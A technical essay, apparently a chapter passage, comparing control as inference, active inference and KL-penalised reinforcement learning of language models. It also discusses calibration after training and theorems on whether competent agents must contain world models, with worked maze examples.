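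p(O = 1 | a) ∝ exp(return of a / α)

The temperature, α, determines how sharply success distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action, given success:

π(a) = p(a) exp(return of a / α) / Z

Here p(a) is the prior policy, the probability of the action before accounting for reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In the maze, the returns are 0.9 for left and 0.45 for right. With α = 0.45, the exponential factors are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72. If the prior is even, the probability of left is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. If the prior gives left only 0.2, the result is

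(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 2.72) = 0.405

so the agent usually goes right, although left has twice the return.

We could get the same probabilities by filtering records. Suppose an agent goes left or right at random, and an experimenter keeps every record of a run to the left but only 36.8% of the records of runs to the right, which is the ratio of the two factors. Of the remaining records, 73.1% will be of runs to the left. So the inferred policy is also an accurate forecast of what the filtered records contain.

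The same policy also comes from maximising expected return minus a penalty for departing from the prior:

J(π) = E[return] − α KL(π ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/p(a)) under π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. If π* is the inferred policy, the objective can be rewritten as

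J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is best when π equals π*. In the maze with an even prior, always going left has an average return of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.312, so it scores 0.588. Choosing at random has no penalty and scores 0.675. The inferred policy has an average return of 0.779 and a penalty of 0.05, which gives the highest possible score, 0.729.

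The objection holds in this setting, because anyone can translate "the agent infers which action would have led to success" into "the agent maximises penalised return" and back without losing anything. Levine notes that one can remove O and attach the exponential factor directly to each state and action. The mathematics stays the same, and he calls the choice a notational convenience. Nobody observes O or counts how often it equals 1, whereas researchers can measure the success that a language model's critic estimates.

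The prior is almost as flexible. Levine points out that one can always move an uneven prior into the reward. A prior of 0.2 on left has the same effect at this temperature as an even prior with 0.62 subtracted from the return for going left. One observer could attribute the agent's choices to a habit of going right and another to a penalty for going left, and neither could tell from the choices alone who was correct.

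However, the equivalence is with *penalised* reward maximisation. An agent that only maximised return would always go left. The inferred policy approaches this as the temperature falls, and at α = 0.1 it goes left 98.9% of the time. The calculation used the exact returns, so the 27% of runs to the right do not reflect doubt about which way is better. An agent that is still learning the maze is uncertain, but the temperature does not measure that uncertainty. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) addresses this harder problem of controlling an unknown system. It reviews K-learning, which modifies the framework to account for statistical uncertainty.

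### Inference that turns into wishful thinking

The equivalence also fails when actions have uncertain results and one takes the inference literally. Suppose that room R now leads to a box with a reward of 2 with probability 0.4, and to an empty box otherwise. The average return from going right is 0.9 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.72, still less than the certain 0.9 from going left. But the inference averages the exponential factors, not the returns. Their average is 0.4 × e⁴ + 0.6 × 1 = 22.4 for going right, compared with 7.39 for going left. With an even prior, the agent therefore goes right 75% of the time.

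This happens because assuming success changes what the agent infers about the maze as well as about its own actions. Given that it went right and succeeded, the probability that it found the full box rises from 0.4 to 0.97. Levine says the resulting agent acts as if it had some control over the environment's dynamics, and warns that its policies can be disastrous. He fixes this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting the inference change only the policy. The agent then compares average returns again and takes the gamble 40% of the time.

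Taken literally, control as inference implies different and usually worse behaviour than reward maximisation. It becomes a relabelling only after a correction that separates what the agent assumes in order to choose (that it will succeed) from what it treats as true of the maze (that the box is usually empty).

### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, also expresses goals as probabilities. It derives from the free energy principle, according to which living things persist by keeping to a limited range of states. An active inference agent has a generative model, which gives the probabilities of hidden states of the world and of the observations they cause. It also has a probability distribution over outcomes, which gives higher probabilities to the outcomes it prefers. *Embodied skillful performance* explains that these prior preferences replace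 a value function. For example, a fish's distribution gives a high probability to being in water. Being on land is therefore improbable, or "surprising" in a technical sense, and the fish acts to avoid it.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, translate rewards into preferences of this kind:

C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

R(s) is the reward in state s, and β is an inverse temperature, so a high β means a strong preference for the best states. If we ignore discounting and consider only the box in which a run ends, β = 2 gives a preference of 0.731 for X and 0.269 for Y. The agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy. When it can see every state, this is

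G = KL(predicted states ‖ preferred states)

Going left always leads to X, so its G is −log 0.731 = 0.31. Going right has a G of −log 0.269 = 1.31, so the agent goes left, where G is lower.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active inference* that matching a distribution is different from spending all one's time in the best state, so this differs from reward maximisation, though the two may look alike. Suppose that S also had a revolving door that leads to X 73.1% of the time and to Y otherwise. Its results would match the preferences exactly, so its expected free energy would be 0, and the agent would choose it over the certain route to X, earning 0.87 on average instead of 1. If β were 10, more than 99% of the preference would be for X, and the agent would go left.

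Da Costa and colleagues prove when active inference maximises reward. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and β goes to infinity, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference does so over any finite number of steps.

The standard scheme falls short because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose that going left leads to a room with two doors, one with a reward of 1 behind it and the other with nothing, and that a lamp in the room shows which is which. Going right gives a certain reward of 0.6. Any fixed sequence that starts with going left, such as "left, then the first door", finds the reward half the time, so an agent using the standard scheme goes right. Sophisticated inference works backwards from the last choice, so it accounts for the agent seeing the lamp before choosing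 a door. An agent using it goes left and gets 1 every time.

When the agent cannot see every state, information matters too. On one common formulation,

−G = information gain + E[log C(o)]

where o is what the agent will observe, and the information gain is how much the observation should change its beliefs about hidden states. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace this term to the way in which active inference encodes goals. Control as inference lacks it, and explores only by making actions more random.

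The information term can outweigh reward. At β = 2, learning how a fair coin has landed is worth log 2 = 0.69, as much as a reward of 0.35, so an agent would give up almost that much reward to look at a coin that affects nothing else. At β = 20, the same information is worth a reward of only 0.035. In the limit that Da Costa and colleagues consider, information can only break ties between equally rewarding courses of action.

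Sajid and colleagues compared agents in a modified version of FrozenLake, a grid game with holes, after removing the reward. The active inference agent kept seeking information, while the Q-learner did not. A model-based reinforcement learner also kept seeking information when it tracked its uncertainty and used Thompson sampling, which means acting on a model drawn at random from those that remain plausible. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference between agents that track their uncertainty and agents that do not than of a difference between active inference and reinforcement learning.

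A critic could try to restore the translation by counting information as another kind of reward, and reinforcement learning researchers do add bonuses for information. But how much the agent will learn from the coin depends on what it has already learned, so the reward function would have to take the agent's beliefs as an input. "It maximises reward" would then be true, but only because "reward" now included a quantity that can't be calculated without knowing those beliefs.

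### What a PID controller "believes"

Predictive language can also fit a system too easily. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, show that even a PID controller can be described as an active inference agent. Their example is a cruise control with a target of 10 km/h.

They give the controller a generative model in which the car's speed settles at the target and the sensors report the speed with some noise. They then assume that errors in the sensor readings carry much less weight than departures from the model, and that the speed settles almost instantly. The controller's estimate of the speed therefore stays at the target, whatever the sensors report. The only way left to reduce the mismatch is to change the readings by changing the speed. If ψ is the reading and η the target, with primes for their rates of change,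 the action a changes according to

da/dt ≈ π₀(η − ψ) + π₁(η′ − ψ′) + π₂(η″ − ψ″)

This is the usual PID formula, differentiated once. The weights π₀, π₁ and π₂ are precisions (inverse variances) and replace the constants K_I, K_P and K_D that an engineer would set.

To reach this result, Baltieri and Buckley also assume that a unit of action changes the speed, the acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration by equal amounts. They acknowledge that actions may not work this way, but argue that a model need not be accurate to be good enough for control. In their simulation, a wind pushes the car off its target speed and the controller brings it back. In their terms, the controller holds a firm belief that the car is doing 10 km/h, whatever its actual speed.

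Baltieri and Buckley add that any criterion of optimality can be recast as a prior, citing the complete class theorem from statistics. They see this as an advantage because it puts an engineer's competing requirements into one set of equations. But the more controllers the vocabulary fits, the less we learn about any one of them by applying it. A cruise control, a bacterium that regulates its chemistry and a human planner may all count as minimising free energy, but we would not learn from this which of them has a map, stores values or would change its behaviour after a revaluation test.

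The redescription was still useful. If the gains are treated as precisions, a controller can estimate them from the size of its errors, which gave Baltieri and Buckley a new tuning rule. They tested it on 20 simulated cars. After a disturbance, the cars with tuned gains built up less total error before they returned to the target speed, though in the example shown in detail, speed and acceleration also became more variable. This is a real claim about learning and behaviour, but it comes from the tuning rule, which an engineer could use without calling any of its numbers beliefs.

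### Is the state corrected, or the world changed?

Active inference describes the tuned controller's gains and its target speed in similar terms. But the tuning rule changes the gains when the errors are larger than the gains imply, whereas the controller responds to a gap between the speed and the target by changing the speed and leaving the target alone. This suggests a way to test any state that somebody calls an expectation, by checking whether a mismatch with the outcome leads the system to correct the state or to change the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

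| State | Outcome that disagrees | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner's V(L) = 1 | Box X is empty | The estimate, which falls to 0.5 |
| Planner's entry "forward from L gives X" | L now leads to Y | The entry |
| Thermostat's set temperature | The room is too cold | The room |
| Cruise control's "belief" in 10 km/h | Wind slows the car | The car's speed |
| Cruise control's tuned gain | Errors are larger than it implies | The gain |
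| Fixed preference of 0.731 for X | A run ends in Y | The agent's next actions, if they can |

The test concerns what the mismatch does, because a state can affect behaviour without one. The Q-learner goes left because its value estimate for left is higher (0.9 against 0.45), and it would do so even if both estimates were exactly right. A fixed preference can instead have a mismatch that nothing corrects. If somebody removed box X for good, every run would end in Y, but the agent's preference for X would still be 0.731. That would be wrong as a forecast on every run.

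The assumption of success in control as inference also functions as a goal. When a run goes badly, the algorithm keeps the assumption and searches for a better policy, rather than lowering the assumed probability of success.

Some states fall between goals and measurements. In Baltieri and Buckley's equations, both the sensor and the prior influence the controller's estimate of the speed, in proportion to their precisions. The estimate stays at the target only because they gave the sensor so little weight. With more weight on the sensor, the estimate would begin to follow the car's actual speed, and so change from a goal into a measurement, though the form of the equations would stay the same. To tell what function a variable has, one therefore has to check the weights rather than rely on its name.

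### The reply from active inference

Some defenders of active inference would say it was a mistake to read preferences as forecasts. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues distinguish a forecast distribution, which predicts the future from the agent's best beliefs, from a target distribution, which specifies the states and observations the agent tries to reach. They insist that prior preferences are not part of the generative model. They think the confusion comes partly from notation, because some papers wrote both the preferences and the model's probabilities for observations as P(o).

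In this version of active inference, as in the correction test, evidence changes the forecast but not the target. The critic's point about the target also holds. If a "prior preference" is neither a forecast nor part of the model, calling it a prior adds nothing to calling it a goal. Da Costa and colleagues likewise note that one can interpret log priors as reward functions and vice versa. Champion and colleagues report that the literature has not settled on one definition of expected free energy, which makes it harder to say what behaviour the theory excludes.

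Millidge and colleagues instead describe an active inference agent as having a single biased model of the world, rather than an unbiased model alongside its goals. The model tends to predict that the agent's preferences will be fulfilled, and this bias makes the agent act. *A tale of two densities* similarly argues that an organism's generative model functions as a control system that keeps the organism within the bounds it needs to survive. *Active Inference and Functional Parametrisation*, a more mathematical paper, suggests that one could regard the inferential role of such models as merely a means to control.

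If the models are for control, it is not a defect that preferences stay the same when observations don't match them. A fish on land should keep its "expectation" of water, even though the expectation is false there. A state that a system ought to keep when it is false seems much more like a goal than a prediction. It is reasonable to reply that the expectation is accurate in a sense, since fish are nearly always in water, and that natural selection has corrected it over many generations. But that correction happened over the history of the species, and the accuracy depends on the fish getting back to water.

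Sajid and colleagues answer the test better by proposing that an agent can learn its preferences. In their account, the agent can build up a distribution over the outcomes it brings about and come to prefer those outcomes. Such a preference changes when outcomes differ from it. Over time it comes to match what usually happens to the agent, much as the habit strength H comes to match how often an agent takes an action. Learned preferences can therefore be predictions, but they predict the agent's typical outcomes, not reward. Sajid and colleagues note that such an agent may settle into behaviour that looks reward-minimising to a reinforcement learning researcher. If the maze agent happened to spend its early runs in Y, it could come to prefer Y. Translating "the agent maximises reward" into predictive language would not produce this definite claim about learning and behaviour.

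### From predicting text to choosing it

The distinction is harder to apply to language models, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same outputs that developers first trained as forecasts. Before reinforcement learning, those outputs easily pass the correction test, because training corrects them against the actual next token.

To stop the model from drifting too far during reinforcement, developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. This is the same objective as in the maze, with the pretrained model as the prior policy. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

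π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is a text, π₀(x) is the pretrained model's probability for it, r(x) is its reward and β is now the weight of the penalty. In Bayesian terms, the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) goes as far as to call this kind of training "essentially a Bayesian inference problem".

The reading has testable consequences. If two answers receive the same reward, training should not change the ratio of their probabilities. For example, a model that phrased a correct answer one way three times as often as another should still do so after training. Without the penalty, training need not preserve the ratio, because a model that always produced the same top-scoring text would receive as much reward as one that alternated between several.

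The filter in the maze has a counterpart here. Suppose somebody generated millions of texts from the pretrained model and kept each with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β). The ideal policy would perfectly predict the distribution of the remaining texts. So one can describe it without contradiction as predicting text, though a different body of text from the pretraining data.

Real models may not be forecasts of this kind, because the result concerns the optimum and developers may stop training long before they reach it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Training also works by sampling the model's own answers and strengthening or weakening them according to reward, and it never compares the model with a filtered collection of texts.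 If the Bayesian reading is right, this process gives the same outcome as correct conditioning, but it is still reward maximisation with a penalty.

### Confidence before and after reinforcement

Calibration tests whether a model's outputs still work as forecasts. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 60% probability are right 60% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after further training that included reinforcement learning. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had found that a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that rescaling its outputs with a single temperature corrected much of the miscalibration. Both results come from models now several generations old.

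The formula for the ideal policy makes this pattern unsurprising. Suppose a pretrained model gives A 60% and B 40% on a set of questions it cannot tell apart, and that A is right on 60% of them. Choosing A earns an average reward of 0.6 and choosing B earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, the best penalised policy gives A a probability of

0.6e⁶ / (0.6e⁶ + 0.4e⁴) = 0.917

The model has learned nothing new about the questions. A is still right only 60% of the time, so 0.917 is much too high as a forecast that A is right. Choosing answers this way is still an improvement, because A earns more reward.

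On questions where the pretrained model was 80% confident and right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9994. Dividing the log-odds by 5.6 in both cases brings the outputs back to about 0.61 and 0.79, so in this example a single temperature nearly undoes the change. The outputs still contain the information behind the forecasts, but one can no longer read them as the forecasts.

### What reinforcement changes inside the model

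If reinforcement mostly reweights answers that a model could already give, much of what the model learned in pretraining should survive. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at 13 points during reinforcement on mathematical problems. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations from all 13 points together. This network breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Because the points shared one autoencoder, each feature kept the same meaning throughout training, and the researchers could measure how much it changed.

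Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 in an early layer and 0.060 in a late one. Features linked to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of new steps became stronger, while some linked to the objects and units in a problem became weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, its score rose from 5% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% of the model after reinforcement. An answer counted only if it was both correct and in the prescribed format. The share of answers in that format rose from 9.2% to 60%, while accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. Much of the apparent improvement in this short training run therefore came from putting answers in a format the grader could read.

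They also took 29 school-level problems that a related model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model before reinforcement, and at least one answer to every problem was correct. A single sample was correct 23.5% of the time on average. Under Korbak and colleagues' formula, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a β of about 0.3 would raise a probability of 0.235 to 0.9. The finding is therefore compatible with reweighting, but it does not show that the trained model matches the formula's ideal policy.

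Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy without regard to format from 30% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues regard this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. The other recent work they review shows the same disagreement on a larger scale, with some researchers reporting that reinforcement only makes a model's existing solutions more likely and others that prolonged training extends the range of problems it can solve. Results from models of 1.5 billion parameters cannot settle the matter for the much larger systems now in use. Another study they cite found that reinforcement mainly affects a minority of tokens, those where the model could plausibly continue in several ways.

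If that is typical, most output probabilities in a trained model will still be close to the pretrained forecasts, and those at the points of decision will have moved furthest towards expressing a choice. The ideal policy shows how the two combine:

log π*(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β − log Z

The first term on the right is the old forecast and the second comes from reward. An observer cannot tell from the output alone how much each contributed. In the maze, a probability of 0.405 for left could come from a prior of 0.2 and a higher return, or from a prior of 0.405 and equal returns. An observer with a copy of the original policy can separate the two contributions, using a calculation that the agent never makes. Comparing 0.405 with the prior of 0.2, and 0.595 with 0.8, gives the difference of 0.45 between the two returns.

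Whether an output is a forecast also depends on who wrote the text. When a trained model assigns probabilities to the next words of a newspaper article, they can be checked against the article, though reinforcement may have made them less accurate. Text the model writes itself cannot provide the same check, because the model's probabilities determine how often each token appears.

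## Whether competence shows that an agent contains a world model

A proof that good performance requires a model of the environment would let researchers conclude that a competent agent has one without examining its internal states. They have looked for such a proof since at least 1970. The early theorem was much weaker than its title implies. Recent theorems establish more, but an agent whose behaviour determines a world model may still not use one.

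### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", which means that it must share the system's structure. They observed that engineers had previously treated modelling as optional.

The online essay *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the example of a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature. Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or warm, and the room reaches 20°C with high, low or no heating respectively. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it keeps the outcome predictable, which they call low entropy. A thermostat that always matches the heating to the weather therefore succeeds perfectly. If the heater had two low settings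 with the same effect, a thermostat that chose between them at random on mild days would do equally well, but it would be needlessly complicated. The theorem excludes it and leaves only regulators that always take the same action in the same state.

So the theorem shows that the simplest successful regulators have deterministic policies, and the "model" is the policy itself. The maze's reflex table would qualify as a model, although it stores nothing about where any move leads. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the policy could even assign the same action to every state. If low heating kept the room at 20°C in all weathers, a heater stuck on low would count as a model of the weather. Predictability is also an odd standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably kept the room at 45°C would meet it.

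John Wentworth, whom the essay quotes, thinks the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title he has seen in mathematics. He considers its claim false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables from information about them. His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) proposes a version in which a limit on how much information the regulator can carry forward forces it to build a model. For example, an agent might explore a large maze and have to compress what it learned into a small memory before it finds out which box holds the reward. It has no room to store a separate route to every box, so it does better to store where each move leads.

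Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, extends the complaint to a result from control theory. According to the internal model principle, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain something that could generate it. The integral term of a cruise control on a steady hill is a simple example. Thobani argues that both results define "internal model" so loosely that systems which use no internal model qualify, and that they therefore give no evidence that an agent needs one. Researchers in artificial life have in fact built many agents that do their tasks without any apparent model. (A 2025 good regulator theorem for embodied agents takes another route, through an observer's interpretation of the agent.)

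### Making an agent choose between bets

Success at one task is a weak premise for concluding that an agent has a world model. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt started from a stronger premise, that the agent can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues summarise the result as showing that such an agent must have learned a causal model of the environment. The 2025 theorem instead covers agents that pursue varied goals in a fixed environment.

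Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer in room L always come on together. An agent with a new goal only needs to know how likely they are to come on after each action. If someone might disconnect the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp sets off the buzzer.

People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an approximation of the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error, so a record of the environment's present state would not qualify.

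The theorem applies to goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal as input along with the history so far. A simple goal is a set of states to reach now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of simple goals, or several alternative sequences joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, this one must succeed at least 54% of the time. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

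To see how this reveals a probability, suppose that the boxes in the maze have passages back to S, and that going left from S now leads to L with probability 0.7 and otherwise to R. An experimenter gives the agent the task of going left from S ten times and betting on the results. The agent's first action places the bet and does not count as one of the ten tries. Going left bets that at most k of the tries will end in L, and going right bets that more than k will.

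| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Right |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Right |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Left |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Left |

A competent agent switches its bet at k = 7. This point is near the middle of the distribution, so it shows roughly how many of the ten tries should succeed. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from k before dividing by the number of tries, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point. If it bet wrongly at k = 6, its chance of winning would fall from 0.650 to 0.350, below the minimum of 0.585 that its failure rate allows.

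The experimenter needs only the opening action, and does not have to look inside the agent or watch the ten tries. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the experimenter recovers all the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that each estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. Each try adds two sub-goals (going left from S, and the outcome), and the opening action adds one more, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most about 0.105. With 100 tries, the depth is 201 and the limit falls to about 0.053.

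Greater depth can compensate for frequent failure. An agent whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible still determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.05 if it maintains that level up to depth 2,001. For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the permitted error at n = 201 and δ = 0.1 is also about 0.01, so an agent could meet the standard while acting as though the event never happened.

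### Agents that look one step ahead

A further theorem covers agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action, its policy does not narrow down any transition probability. Suppose that left and right lead from S to L with the same probability, and the agent's goal is to be in L next. The two moves are equally good whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. The agent's choices can show that one action is at least as likely to work as another, but not how likely either is.

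Richens and colleagues also tested the recovery procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using simpler bets, between a run of successes and a run of failures. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's premise did not hold, but the procedure still worked fairly well. At a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Raising the maximum depth to 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because the agents' own knowledge now limited the accuracy.

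These agents were model-based, so the experiment is good evidence that researchers can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. It does not test whether an agent designed without a model acquires one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees which state it is in. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

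An agent that chooses at random may take either bet, so the experimenter has to find where "at most k" becomes the more likely choice. This weakens the guarantee, raising the limit on the error from 0.105 to 0.189 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 tries. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, even though its choices contain no information about P.

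The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent only has to get its opening bet right. It can then wander at random, because the goals refer to the true states and it has unlimited time, so it will eventually have gone left from S ten times. Cifuentes accepts that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities, and a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

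Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. A bet on at most 7 successes in ten tries covers 968 sequences of successes and failures. The experimenter can instead offer one sequence against another, such as three successes in a row against a single failure. If going left leads to L with probability 0.7, the agent should prefer three successes (0.343) to one failure (0.3), but one failure to four successes (0.240). From these two choices alone, the experimenter can infer that the probability is between 0.682 and 0.725. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

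### From Q-values back to the maze

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's Q-values instead of its choices between goals. They assume that the experimenter also knows its policy and the reward function. The Bellman equation is the condition that exact Q-values satisfy:

Q(s, a) = E[reward + γ × value of the next state]

In the original maze, the Q-learner's entry for left is 0.9. The move brings no reward and the discount is 0.9, so the next state must have a value of 1. Of the two rooms, only L has that value, so left must lead there. An outsider can therefore work out the layout of the maze from entries meant only to estimate returns.

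This would not work if both boxes gave a reward of 1. L and R would both have a value of 1, and both entries at S would be 0.9, whichever room each move led to. Researchers call this value equivalence, because different dynamics produce the same values. In any deterministic maze with a single goal, a state's value depends only on its distance from the goal, so two states equally far from it have the same value.

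The problem is worse when moves have random outcomes. Suppose the original maze had a third room, T, with a value of 0.75. An entry of 0.81 for left could then mean that left leads to L 80% of the time and otherwise to R, or that it leads to L 60% of the time and otherwise to T.

Values for additional rewards can settle the question. Letcher and colleagues introduce P-learning, which reverses Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts values until they fit the environment, whereas P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts a guess about the environment until the Bellman equation holds. In the simplest version, the update for one state and action is

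P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q)

where P lists the guessed probabilities of each next state, Q lists the agent's Q-values for the action under each goal, M contains what each next state would be worth under each goal, and α is the step size.

Suppose the maze agent has learned to pursue two separate goals, reaching X and reaching Y, each with a reward of 1. Its Q-values for going left are 0.9 for X and 0 for Y. An experimenter first guesses that going left is equally likely to lead to L or R. If that were true, going left would be worth 0.45 for each goal, which is too low for X and too high for Y. With α = 1, the first two updates raise the estimated probability of L from 0.5 to 0.905 and then to 0.982, and further updates move it towards 1. With too few goals, P-learning still converges, but to an answer that depends partly on the initial guess.

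The number of goals needed depends on the environment. In a finite deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, though not for the maze in which both boxes give a reward of 1. In a finite environment where outcomes are partly random, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states, but fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible results.

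### Models recovered from model-free agents

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on agents trained by a form of Q-learning, without an explicit model, so their experiments are more informative about implicit models than those of Richens and colleagues. In FourRooms, a small grid environment, one goal was enough for near-perfect recovery when moves were deterministic. A windy version required 4 goals, and one with teleporting required 20.

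Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to control a two-jointed arm in Reacher, using only four goals, all fingertip positions. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. A likely reason is that P-learning depends on the Q-values being consistent with one another. Temporal-difference training pushes them towards consistency under the true dynamics, even while they are still inaccurate estimates of return.

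The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies did almost as well as possible on goals unlike any the agent had learned, such as reaching a particular joint velocity.

They also compared networks of different depths and widths. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its recovered model was −0.98, so agents that performed better tended to have more accurate models. This does not establish that the accuracy of the models caused the better performance, since a larger network could both improve performance and make the Q-values more consistent.

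In MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, Letcher and colleagues recovered one model from an agent trained on positions and another from an agent trained on velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers conclude that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But both models were extracted with the same procedure, which may have caused some of the errors they share.

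### Determining a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A critic can go further and object that the extraction algorithm does all the inferring.

An agent could choose its bets on going left from a table with 11 entries, one for each k from 0 to 10. The table lists "right" up to k = 6 and "left" from k = 7. With a simple rule for returning to S and going left, this agent would be as good at these bets as any agent could be. The number 0.7 appears nowhere in the table, so the experimenter has to work it out from the point where the entries change.

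A lookup table could meet the theorem's conditions without being too large for a real agent, because the proof requires competence on only a small subset of the possible goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a table covering all of them would quickly become too large. But in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a table covering ten-try bets on every transition would need only 20 × 5 × 20 × 11 = 22,000 entries, which is a small file.

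A better answer from Richens and colleagues is that interpretability researchers rely on the same kind of evidence. They train a probe to read, say, a board position from a network's activations, and count its success as evidence that the network has information about the board. But they fit each probe to a particular network, so it can be unclear whether the information was in the network, the probe or both. The algorithm that recovers a model from behaviour is the same for every agent and isn't trained on correct answers. It also recovers the environment's actual probabilities, whereas older representation theorems may fit beliefs and a utility function even to the choices of a policy that acts at random.

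The theorem is a good answer to the objection that the experimenter invented the model. Whoever or whatever filled in the table's probabilities needed enough information about the environment to get the bets right. The theorem therefore sets a minimum on what an agent or its designer must learn. But this does not mean that the agent has the information in a form it can use for anything else.

Interpretability researchers usually also intervene on an agent's activations to test whether it uses the information they encode. Richens and colleagues worry that this is circular, since an agent that responds appropriately to interventions must already have a causal model. But the experimenter does not have to assume that the agent will respond appropriately. If its behaviour stays the same or becomes erratic, the test counts against the claim that it uses a world model.

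The original Q-learner's values determine a model of the maze's layout, but the agent doesn't use that model. In the second revaluation test, after the rooms had swapped boxes, it still went left. Its entry for left was still 0.9, although R, not L, was now worth 1. An outsider who repeated the earlier calculation would now wrongly conclude that left leads to R, which nothing in the agent's experience suggested. This model makes the agent's choice look reasonable, because a planner using it would also go left, but the agent went left because its entry for left, 0.9, was higher than its entry for right, 0.45.

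A similar test would show whether an agent relies on the table of bets. Suppose the probability of reaching L by going left drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and the agent observes many outcomes of going left while no bets are on offer. The table's four entries for k from 3 to 6 are now wrong, and these observations don't correct them. An agent that calculates its bets from a stored probability would only need to revise that number to place all the bets correctly, without practice.

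The results from Reacher also don't settle whether the agent itself uses the model. The information in the Q-values was good enough to plan with, but it was the researchers who extracted the model and trained the new policies in it. The original agent had learned to pursue fingertip positions, and nothing in the experiment suggests it could have planned for a velocity by itself.

### Agents trained on one reward

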